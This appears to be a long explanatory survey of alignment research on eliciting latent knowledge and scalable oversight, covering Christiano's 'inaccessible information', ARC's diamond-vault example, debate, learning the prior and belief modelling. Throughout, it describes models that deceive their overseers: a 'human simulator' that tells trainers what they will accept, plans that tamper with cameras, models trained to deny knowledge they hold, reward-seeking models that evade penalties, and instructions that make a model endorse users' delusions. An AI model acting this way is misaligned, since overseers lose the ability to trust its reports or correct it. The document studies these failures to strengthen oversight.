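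One commenter objected to counting transferred information as accessible, because the simplest model that answers the checkable questions might give false answers to the others. Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts. A model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kg has not made Neptune's weight accessible. He also sketched a more formal version, which treats each piece of information as a function *f* from possible worlds to answers. A function *f*\* is accessible by transfer if there is some way *R* of encoding functions as inputs, and some input *r*\*, such that

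the simplest rule taking *R*(*f*) to *f*(real world) for every accessible *f* also takes *r*\* to *f*\*(real world).

The commenter answered that correct transfer doesn't help a developer much if they can't tell it from incorrect transfer. This seems right, and it means that information can be accessible in Christiano's sense even when no one has good reason to rely on it.

### Three models that answer questions

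Suppose the developer now tries to train the model to report what it knows about Alice. She designs a loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a penalty for giving answer *y* to question *x*. It penalises wrong answers where she can check them, and inconsistent or implausible answers where she can't. Christiano compares three models that this training might produce:

- M reports checkable facts, such as what Alice will say;
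- M\* uses everything M has learned, and also explains what is going on in Alice's head;
- BAD gives whichever answer *y* will make *L*(*x*, *y*) lowest.

The developer wants M\*, which is more complex than M because it contains extra machinery for describing Alice's thoughts. Since training tends to find simple models, the loss has to penalise M enough to outweigh this extra complexity. This is easy to do by requiring plausible, consistent answers, because M contains no account of Alice's thoughts and won't generate a credible made-up one by itself.

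BAD passes the same test. It replaces the question "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer to this question will satisfy the trainer?" The trainer can observe her own reaction, so the new question is about accessible information, and M's machinery can already answer it. BAD therefore needs only a description of the replacement, which may be much simpler than the machinery M\* needs to translate its knowledge.

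While the model is weak, M\* may still win, because BAD predicts the trainer badly. This advantage disappears as the model learns more about people and about its own training. One can write the comparison as an inequality. Let *e* be the loss M\* suffers because the truth sometimes looks wrong to the trainer, and *b* the loss BAD suffers because it sometimes mispredicts her. Let *c*(M\*) and *c*(BAD) be the complexity that each adds to M, and λ the strength of training's preference for simple models. Training favours M\* only if

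*e* + λ*c*(M\*) < *b* + λ*c*(BAD).

Suppose the truth looks wrong to the trainer on a fraction *e* = 2% of questions. Before accounting for complexity, M\* is 8 points ahead of a weak model that mispredicts her on 10% of questions, but 1.9 points behind a strong model that mispredicts her on 0.1%. The developer can improve the trainer's checks until *e* is zero, but then the two models tie on loss and the simpler one has the advantage. Christiano concluded that even a developer who did everything right might have little control over which model she got.

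Christiano looked for ways to make training favour honest reporting. BAD computes what is true and then what to say, so honest reporting should take slightly less computation, and a developer could penalise computation. But he thought that replacing the preference for simple models with a preference for models that use little computation would make the system uncompetitive. A developer could also withhold information about how training works, so that the model can't predict the loss. Christiano distrusted this because it relies on a capable model failing to infer its own situation.

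Some readers doubted that there is always an answer to bring out. One argued that if nothing can settle what Alice is "really" thinking, the question may have no unique answer, and people should want a useful description of her instead. This objection has some force for questions about thoughts, but much less for questions about facts such as how much money is in a bank account.

### The diamond and the camera

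*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), restated the problem with an example that makes the missing fact as plain as possible. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. A *predictor* takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a *planner* searches for actions whose predicted video they would like.

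Nobody has to understand the actions, so the system can use plans that an overseer would never have approved in advance. But this approach shares the weakness of outcome reward, because a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce a perfect video of a diamond on its pedestal.

The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, though. If the camera will show a diamond only because a thief has tampered with the camera, a model that did not represent the thief's actions would mispredict the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter honestly answers no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

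One proposal is to train the reporter while a weak AI runs the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and label the answers with confidence. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that people can't follow.

To show how asking the model could fail, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supposes that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The *direct translator* answers questions by looking up where the predictor places the diamond and converting this into the human's terms. The *human simulator* answers by working out what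 a human would conclude from the video and the actions alone. The direct translator corresponds to M\* and the human simulator to BAD.

As long as people understand everything in the training cases, the two reporters give the same answers, so their loss is the same. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. When the stronger AI later finds a plan that fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

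More cameras might help, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats installing them as sensible. But it aims for a solution that doesn't depend on an arms race between the sensors and the vault's planner, and it expresses doubt that adding sensors would work against a sufficiently sophisticated planner.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a deliberately pessimistic method. One person proposes a training strategy, another describes a plausible case in which it fails, and any such case counts against the strategy, however unlikely it is. The vault example therefore shows that honest training data does not guarantee an honest model, but it gives no estimate of how often training would produce the human simulator.

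### Where the problem stands in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress towards a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to see clearly why the problem is hard. In one two-month prize round, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for the best of them. It was still working on the problem in 2026.

Friedl and colleagues have since made part of the difficulty precise. They call an answer honest if it is the model's best guess. If Y is the variable in question, *o* is what the model observes, and P_A is the probability the model assigns, then the answer *y* is honest when

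P_A(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(Y = *y*′ | *o*) for every alternative *y*′.

A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% record and repeats one of their rare mistakes gives an honest but false answer. If he were paid for every call that an infallible video review later confirmed, he would still do best by giving his honest guess. Rewarding true answers can thus encourage honest ones, but problems arise when the reviewers are wrong.

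Two theorems show why a model trained to answer questions may not report what it knows. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, then any model that earns the best possible reward under all conditions will report the evaluator's opinion instead of its own. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because a model can't exploit mistakes it can't predict. If the evaluator is perfect during training but fallible elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or one that simulates the evaluator. For example, suppose a model learns from an engineer's correct labels whether code contains bugs. The labels fit both a model that predicts bugs and one that predicts what the engineer would say, but the two models give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

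The theorem is somewhat weaker than the title suggests. For a perfect evaluator, it rules out only certainty, and it applies only to training methods that are indifferent between equally capable models. It might not apply to a method that inspects a model's internals or otherwise tends to favour honest models. The proof also assumes that the model and developer share a set of variables, which may be optimistic. If Alice is coughing because of a kind of microscopic machine that nobody has thought of, no human variable corresponds to the cause.

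Experiments on language models have had some success at drawing out hidden knowledge in easier cases. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested ways to help an auditor, itself a language model, guess the secret. The most effective was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue from there. A model can therefore reveal knowledge that it denies having when asked directly. But the researchers had planted the secrets, so they could check the auditor's guesses. An overseer with no independent way to check could not tell whether the auditor was right.

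*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which the developer trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells it which quality applies. When people later use the model, the developer asks it for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. Models can learn how answers change as oversight improves, but the method also needs that learning to transfer to an ideal evaluator, which took no part in the training. A model that had learned to satisfy each evaluator might extend the pattern correctly, or it might only learn what people imagine an ideal evaluator would like to hear.

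The lack of a test also makes it hard to hand this research over to AI. A 2026 Anthropic post on automating alignment research lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to problems such as deception, which have public benchmarks. When a task is hard to supervise, people can misjudge the work and miss an automated researcher's errors.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he writes that evidence from recent years makes it look more likely that penalties for bad behaviour will produce models that still seek reward and just get better at avoiding the penalty. ARC now aims to explain mechanically why a trained network behaves as it does. Someone who knew why a model's answers were right during training could predict when they would stop being right. For example, the model might answer truthfully only when its situation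 looks like training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is far from being able to do this for a large model. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites competitors to improve ARC's methods for estimating the outputs of small, untrained networks with random weights. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before such AI arrives.

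### Strategies that nobody can recognise

An overseer who can't access a model's knowledge could do without it and rely on what she can check. Christiano argues in a 2020 essay that this would put her at a disadvantage against AI systems with other goals, even if a good strategy existed for her.

Suppose an AI system can gain influence by following strategy A, and will eventually use that influence for an arbitrary purpose, such as making paperclips. There may be a strategy A\* that gains just as much influence in the short term and gives people what they want in the long term. If every A has such an A\*, people with AI help need not lose to systems that don't serve them. Christiano calls this *strategy-stealing*. But people can only use A\* if they can recognise it. If "A leads to many paperclips" is accessible and "A\* leads to human flourishing" is not, a developer can train a system to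 find A but cannot train one to find A\*.

He illustrates the harm with a company that makes every decision by A/B tests, which show two versions to different customers and keep whichever scores better on an easily measured number. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, it would struggle to hire, and it would get into trouble with regulators. A rival could speed this up by offering it deals with visible gains and hidden harms.

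The example is persuasive for a company that ignores everything outside its tests. Real companies that test heavily also have managers who notice when the engineers are leaving, and an overseer can likewise use judgement as well as measurements. Her disadvantage depends on how much of what matters she misses even when she uses both.

The overseer might try to avoid judging the distant future by asking the AI only to keep people safe, well resourced and able to decide later. Christiano thought this would still require inaccessible information. To know whether a plan leaves people in a good position next year, she has to know which technologies will prove valuable, who really controls the money, and whether someone is manipulating her. One commenter suggested measuring a person's position by how well, on average, they could pursue a wide range of goals. The commenter acknowledged that nobody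 can observe this either, because it depends on what the person could achieve if they had different goals.

Christiano also argued that making people flourish requires one particular quantity to be accessible, while a dangerous system can arise if *any* long-term goal is accessible, provided that gaining influence helps to achieve it. For example, a system that has learned to predict its total reward over the next fifty minutes might extend this to the next fifty years and start planning for that.

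This example depends on the same long-range transfer that Christiano doubted. If short-range predictions don't extend to decades, fifty-year reward is also a less likely goal. Christiano answered that a model operating far outside its training will still do something with whatever planning ability it has, and that the goal it ends up with need not be one anyone could have specified neatly. This makes a dangerous goal possible but gives little indication of how probable it is. He also left open whether developers would build such a system on purpose or by accident.

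### Understanding models instead of searching for them

Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, took the argument as a case against the usual way of building AI. His *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People successfully train a model to predict where the planets will appear in the sky, then want it to state the laws of motion. Since they don't know the laws themselves, they can reward only descriptions that are short and seem plausible, and these may not be true.

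Flint blames the method of searching through an enormous number of possible models and keeping the one that scores best. Engineers design most things, from toothbrushes to aeroplanes, and have reasons to expect them to work. They don't make chopsticks, for example, by producing sticks of random shapes and then grading them. He concludes that people have to look inside a model and understand how it works to know whether it is honest.

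Christiano agreed that design's success in other fields was a reason for hope. But in AI, search was working much better than design, and there were no competitive designs to imitate. He thought AI systems might one day do the designing, which would let design benefit from large amounts of computing power too. Until then, he preferred to prepare for a world that relied on search.

Another participant pointed out that a transparent design may not stay transparent. Suppose engineers understand every part of a system when they switch it on, and then give it a book to read. The system learns from the book by carrying out its own search, and the engineers may understand the result no better than they understand today's networks, even though they understand the learning method.

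Another objection is that Flint's model may not contain Newton's laws at all. Ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky quite well with models that did not include gravity. A model that predicts which actions will go well may similarly rely on patterns that don't explain why they will. In that case, even an honest reporter could give the overseer little explanation, but it could still report how confident the model is, which would often be enough for her to act on.

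### Whether some loss is unavoidable

The researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's essay for the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020, was less worried about transfer. He often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a very long time. This assumes that human reasoning keeps working far beyond what anyone has checked, and Shah thought it reasonably likely that AI reasoning would inherit this property. The main danger would then be that an AI applies sound reasoning to the wrong goal.

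Shah's reply makes the problem smaller if he is right about AI reasoning, but it doesn't give the overseer a way to find out whether he is right. BAD reasons well and still gives wrong answers wherever the trainer is wrong.

A later reviewer of the essay was more pessimistic than either of them. Christiano hoped that some method would unlock inaccessible information and so remove the competitive disadvantage. The reviewer thought that safety and performance probably trade off inherently, so that any such method would either open a new route of attack or reduce performance. For example, amplification trained by imitation aims at what a person would come up with after thinking for a certain time, and debate aims at what would convince a human judge. Both are substitutes for what people want. A system that maximises paperclips loses no performance by going through a substitute, because it uses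 everything it knows to reason about paperclips directly.

That is a good reason to expect a loss from those two methods, but it doesn't show that every possible method would involve one. A working direct translator would let people use the model's knowledge without a substitute, and nobody has shown that this would require a large loss. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern whether training guarantees honesty, and leave open how much would be lost in achieving it. In an earlier discussion of the same claim, one participant granted that safety in the ordinary sense obviously requires giving something up, but thought it much less obvious that a large sacrifice is necessary to prevent the specific disaster of an AI system taking control of a large share of the world's resources.

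The reviewer concluded that the practical step was to secure a period in which safe superhuman systems are in use and nobody deploys unsafe ones of comparable power, and to build defences during it. A safe system could then perform worse than an unsafe one without losing to it. As of 2026, Christiano expects efforts to gain time to add only months or years, not decades, and thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not even with dramatic evidence of severe risk.

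## Proposals for giving the overseer the model's knowledge

Researchers have proposed several ways to achieve or approach informed oversight, mostly by having AI systems help the overseer. The proposals are largely theoretical and differ in which kinds of the model's knowledge they could give the overseer.

### Amplification and universality

An overseer strengthened by amplification may still miss something the model has learned. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define the conditions under which an overseer would miss nothing. Roughly, a question-answering system is *universal* if, for any computation, the system is better informed than that computation when given slightly more computing power.

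This requires a way to determine what a computation "believes". We can ask A, but C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves which positions it "believes" are good. Christiano thought that linear regression probably "knows" nothing that its user doesn't. It is easy to match by this standard, because the user can read off the slope and work out what it implies.

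It also requires a meaning for "better informed". A can't be more accurate than C about every single quantity, because even a true piece of news will move some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead takes the viewpoint of an observer with expectations E. Write E_A and E_C for the expectations of A and C. A *epistemically dominates* C if, for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

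E[ X | Φ(E_A, E_C) ] = E[ E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C) ].

In words, the observer keeps trusting A's estimate whatever she learns about C's. Suppose A expects a product launch to sell 100,000 units and C, the model, expects 150,000. An observer who hears both numbers and still expects 100,000 thinks A has already accounted for any useful information behind C's estimate. If she moves to 120,000, she thinks C's estimate reflects information that A has missed.

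Approval reward from an overseer who dominates the model wastes nothing, at least in the observer's view. Such an overseer would also be hard to fool. If the model designs a computer with a working backdoor, the overseer knows about the backdoor. The model might still get lucky by relying on an assumption that the overseer thinks is silly but that turns out to be true. A developer who searches through many models may also find one that fools the overseer, so Christiano would require the overseer to dominate the whole search as well as the resulting model.

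Christiano had the most difficulty with programs that a search selects because they fit historical data, the kind of model he and Dai discussed. Suppose such a program reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer who can see the records can follow the reasoning, notice that the rules explain the data well, and come to believe them herself. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is a harder case. The simulation may imply a lot about Alice and Bob, who are in the room, but the overseer can't learn any of this without a hypothesis that connects atoms to people. Christiano hoped that finding this hypothesis would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

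In a stranger example, the program predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers under mathematical constraints and reading off one entry. There is an argument that the other entries should also encode accurate beliefs, but finding that argument may be much harder than finding the program, and there may be no such argument for other successful programs. The overseer would have to work out from the program's success what the entries refer to and whether to trust them. Christiano thought a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably do this, but he worried much more about opaque programs that "just work" than about AI systems that design other AI systems. He did not think any practical version of amplification or debate was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

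The definition is also unfinished. It depends on an observer, so A has to know every fact the observer knows. One commenter pointed out that A would fail if the observer had just thought of a random number. Another objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour alone. Christiano avoids choosing one interpretation by requiring A to do at least as well as all the reasonable ones, but he has no precise account of which ones are reasonable.

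### Learning the prior

Dai had asked whether the overseer could look at the model's training data. The overseer can't read billions of records, but in 2020 Christiano proposed a method, which he called learning the prior, for giving her the knowledge they contain. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

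A learner's prior is what it treats as likely before seeing any data. The prior determines which explanation the learner chooses when several fit the data equally well. In Barnes's example, a network learns to recognise dog breeds from photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The photos fit both "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "if the bottom half of the picture is white, it's a husky". People find the second rule absurd, but a network may learn it, and will then misclassify huskies on grass.

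Christiano proposes using people's prior in place of the network's. Let *D* be a set of past cases, each a situation *x* with a known result *y*, and let *D*\* be a set of new cases. The method searches for written background knowledge, *z*, as follows.

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for *z* are, and the developer trains a model to predict their judgements.
2. People take a candidate *z* as given, look at a past case *x*, and estimate how likely each possible result is. The developer trains a model to predict these estimates too.
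3. With the help of both models, the developer searches for the *z* that maximises

   log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

   where the sum runs over all the cases in *D*. As the search reaches new candidates, people judge some of those, and the developer retrains the models.
4. People use the winning *z* to judge a random sample of *D*\*, and the developer trains a final model to imitate them on the rest.

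Each person considers only one past case at a time. In practice, people would probably compare two candidates instead of scoring each one.

In an invented example, *D* is the records of 100 product launches, each a success or a failure. Without background knowledge, people give each actual result a probability of 50%. The table uses natural logarithms to compare this baseline with two possible rules.

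| Background knowledge *z* | Prior | Probability given to each actual result | Log prior + log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 0 − 69.3 = −69.3 |
| Shops restock in September, so autumn launches do better | 1 in 100 | 80% | −4.6 − 22.3 = −26.9 |
| Products with an even number of letters in their names do better | 1 in a million | 80% | −13.8 − 22.3 = −36.1 |

The two rules fit the records equally well, and the restocking rule wins because people find it more plausible. But enough evidence can overcome people's scepticism. If the rule about letters had given each result a probability of 90%, its score would have been about −24.4 and it would have won.

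This method is the most direct answer to Christiano's problem of an action X that works for reasons nobody can discover. The text *z* can state that X works in certain circumstances, much as doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain before they knew why, and the overseer can approve of X in advance. The method also lets the overseer use their own prior to choose between explanations that fit a track record equally well.

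However, the results in *D* are only what somebody recorded. If past managers raised sales with hidden discounts that later hurt the business, a *z* that recommends such discounts may fit the records very well. The overseer's prior counts against this *z* only if she finds the advice suspicious.

If everything worked, the final answers would approximate those of a person who had studied all of *D* and updated her beliefs correctly. Barnes argued that amplification and debate can't offer this by themselves. When a model knows an answer only because it learned from a huge dataset, the overseer can refuse to trust the answer, hope that it's right, or work through the dataset again for every such question, which is very slow.

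The networks in this scheme only imitate people, on cases from the same pool as their training examples. People extrapolate from past to future. This makes the networks' answers reliable on average, but they could still fail in rare cases. One commenter imagined a model that trains on *N* human answers, then answers 10*N* more questions, with a 1/(10*N*) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. The chance of at least one catastrophic answer is only about 10% during training, but 63% during use. Christiano agreed that developers would need some other protection against failures this rare.

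### When the background knowledge is too long to read

A few pages of *z* could hold a good business adviser's rules of thumb, but not everything a large network learns from its data. Barnes thought that a text encoding all that a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, and that it was even less clear how to write instructions about protein folding that a person could follow. Searching for a good *z* is also a problem, because a developer can't adjust text by gradient descent as she can a network's parameters.

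Christiano's first answer was to let *z* be as large as a library and have people consult it through amplification or debate. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why this helps people make predictions from *z* but not judge its prior probability. To make one prediction, a person needs only the relevant passages, just as she might look up a few Wikipedia articles. But the prior covers all of *z*, and she can consider only a little of it at once.

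Suppose *z* consists of 1,000 statements and she thinks each is 99% likely to be true. If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 99%. She therefore needs to know how the statements depend on one another, and she may not be able to learn this by checking a few at a time. For example, three statements about the roll of a four-sided die could be "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4". Each pair has a ¼ probability of being true together, and so do all three. If the last statement is instead "it is 2 or 3", each pair still has a ¼ probability of being true together, but all three can't be true. A dishonest debater could cite the probabilities for pairs as evidence that all the statements are true.

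Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, hoped at first that each statement might depend on only a few others. His counterexample starts from a sentence about huskies looking like wolves and changes it by tiny steps into "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, so there is nowhere to draw a boundary. Irving and Rohin Shah concluded that researchers would have to learn when it is misleading to judge statements in small groups, so that they know how large a safety margin to leave.

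Barnes also considered making *z* a neural network with written labels, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then run the parts they can't follow and still reason about what those parts mean. The labels might be wrong, since a snow detector labelled as a husky detector would do just as well on the original photos. The prior is supposed to catch such errors, because a person who saw the "husky detector" respond to snow, with no contribution from ears or tail, would find the label implausible. Christiano later came to think that *z* would have to resemble the structure of the network it competes with. Learning the prior would then require much the same thing as understanding the network, and he acknowledged that this might partly restate the original problem.

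Keeping learned knowledge readable may mean giving up some performance. In a recent experiment, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues had one language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions of another, to raise the second model's reward without changing its parameters. In one setting, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions stated this policy openly, and the behaviour stopped when the researchers deleted the passages responsible. But in two of the three settings, even the best instructions earned less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. The instructions were also sometimes hard to interpret. After one clean-up, an innocent-looking instruction to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model endorse delusions.

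### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system gives an answer, another tries to show that it's wrong, and a human overseer decides which one wins. The opponent has an incentive to bring up whatever counts against the answer, so the overseer doesn't have to discover the model's knowledge herself.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it through that input. The reviewer picks out a step that calls a software library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code. If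 each round splits a claim into ten parts and pursues one of them, six rounds narrow a million steps to one, and the judge sees only sixty claims.

In the original theory, a judge limited to short computations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE includes problems that would take far too long to solve directly but need only a moderate amount of memory. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano extended this result to a still larger class by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know where the debate went next. But when they had people debate physics problems, they found a difficulty they could not fix.

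### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can often produce a long argument that contains a fatal error, although neither side knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors, so he picks a number *X* and argues that there are none below *X* and none above it. His opponent can prove that he is wrong, but she can't say which half is false without knowing roughly where the factors lie. He can reply that her proof must also have a mistake somewhere. A judge could probably learn to distrust the dishonest argument in this example, but Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell such arguments from honest ones in the physics debates.

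The dishonest debater can build these arguments step by step. He chooses a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely if it's wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports his answer. After he repeats this many times, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 20 at random finds the error 2% of the time. Honest arguments are long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two, and each had about thirty claims with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

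Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would reveal a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it remains sound unless many steps are wrong. They thought no such argument exists for many important decisions. Experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because much of their confidence comes from experience. A model trained on records of what worked is in a similar position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a computation may be short for the AI even when the version a human could check is too long to write out. This was one reason Barnes and Christiano turned to methods like learning the prior.

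### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that a debater can no longer benefit from hiding flaws in their own case. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

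In the RSA example, Bob might give "no factor below *X*" and "no factor above *X*" a probability of 50% each. Alice's conclusion follows only if both are nearly certain, so she has to show that one of his estimates is too low, and she can't do that without knowing where the factors are. Bob no longer has to work out which claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does.

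They prove two main guarantees. An honest Alice wins against any Bob if she can split her claim into solvable parts in a stable way. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the verdict on the whole. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims all to be true. Lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. If only 60 of the 100 need to be true, the same change makes almost no difference. For a program, Alice might provide many overlapping tests so her case doesn't depend on any single test.

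The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell such arguments from false ones, and they consider rejecting them the safe choice. But rejecting a true claim also creates a safety problem of the kind Christiano worried about, since a rival who rewards results could still act on the claim. The size of the problem depends on how many useful truths have a stable argument, which the theorems don't address.

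The main results apply to yes-or-no questions where whichever answer is correct has a proof that someone with access to human judgement could check step by step. They also assume that training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, which real training may not do. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and a July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

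### Modelling what the overseer gets wrong

A developer could also leave the overseer's knowledge as it is and correct for her mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a well-known failure in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly. A developer who knew what the viewers believed could treat the high rating as approval of grasping, which the viewers wanted, rather than of hovering in front of the camera.

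Lang and Forré describe everything the AI does in one attempt, *ξ*, by the strength of certain features, such as "the ball is in the hand". Let λ_ω(*ξ*) be how strongly feature ω is really present, and *R*(ω) how much the person values it. The true value of the attempt, or return, is

G(*ξ*) = Σ λ_ω(*ξ*) *R*(ω).

The person sees only an observation *o*, such as a video, and believes that each feature is present to degree ε_ω(*o*). Her rating is therefore

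G_O(*o*) = Σ ε_ω(*o*) *R*(ω).

If the developer knows the beliefs ε as well as the ratings, she can try to solve for the values *R* and then apply them to what really happened.

Suppose the features are "grasped" and "damaged". The person gives a 10 to a video in which she believes the robot grasped the ball safely, and a 4 to one in which she believes it grasped and damaged the ball, so damage must lower her rating by 6. If the robot later damages the ball out of her sight and she rates the video 10, the developer can correct the rating to 4.

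This fails if she never believes, in any video, that the ball is damaged, because her ratings are then consistent with any value she might assign to damage. The ratings determine the true return if her beliefs across all the observations *linearly cover* the combinations of features that can occur, meaning that adding and subtracting multiples of her beliefs can produce every such combination. She can miss the damage when it happens, as long as she has rated other cases in which she believed the ball was damaged.

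This would be very useful when a model foresees more than its overseer, because she could teach it her values on cases she understands. But the developer still needs to know which features are really present, and in the hard cases that is the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge. Lang and Forré also recognise that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader belief model can replace the true one if it meets the covering condition and can represent every return and rating function compatible with the true one. They suggest building the broader model from the internal features of a large AI model, which would work if a linear translation could turn those features into the person's concepts in a way that fits her beliefs. The proposal is preliminary, and it would fail if the AI model's concepts didn't translate into hers.

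### Whether checking is easier than producing

Amplification and debate rely to some extent on the premise that people can check work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike has argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. People can also see who won a match they couldn't have played in and compare phones they couldn't build.

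John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that checking something isn't easier than producing it in general. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. An engineer can build a computer without a backdoor by not adding one, but someone else inspecting the computer has to check every place a backdoor could be. The example of cat pictures with hidden messages has the same structure.

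Wentworth's objection seems right as a general claim, and Leike's examples give less support to approval reward than they first appear to. The spectator sees the final score and the buyer tries the phone, so both judge results, and neither has to predict whether an unfamiliar tactic or circuit design will work. Peer review is a closer comparison because reviewers judge the reasoning, but mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

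Checking a design may take too long even when it is easier than producing the design. If a design represents a thousand years of human work and checking it takes a hundredth as long, the check still takes ten years. Debate reduces this burden because the opponent looks for the backdoor and the judge only has to confirm it. Leike's premise that checking is easier then needs to hold only for the last small claim. But this works only if the opponent can find the flaw, which it can't do in the case of obfuscated arguments.

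Knowledge from historical data poses a particular difficulty, because the evidence for a weak pattern may be spread over thousands of records. If an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, it takes roughly 10,000 cases for the difference to reach even twice the usual random error, so a debater can't settle the matter by pointing to a single record. Once someone has stated the pattern, a computer can quickly count the cases, and the overseer can trust the count without knowing why the pattern holds. But when a model's prediction combines a million such patterns that nobody has put into words, the overseer can't check them this way until someone states them.

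## How well models trained on past records foresee outcomes

Christiano's argument depends on the assumption that a model trained on past records can foresee results that a competent overseer cannot. Researchers can test this fairly directly by describing a case to a model and a group of experts, asking both to predict the result, and comparing the predictions with what happened.

### Predicting the results of research

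The closest match to Christiano's case comes from AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to predict which idea in each pair would win on more standard tests. The training set had 6,000 pairs from older papers, and the test set had 1,585 newer pairs.

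A model could do well on such a test just by having read the answers. Every test pair therefore included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, and the system could look up only papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also asked each question twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and marked the prediction wrong if the answer changed.

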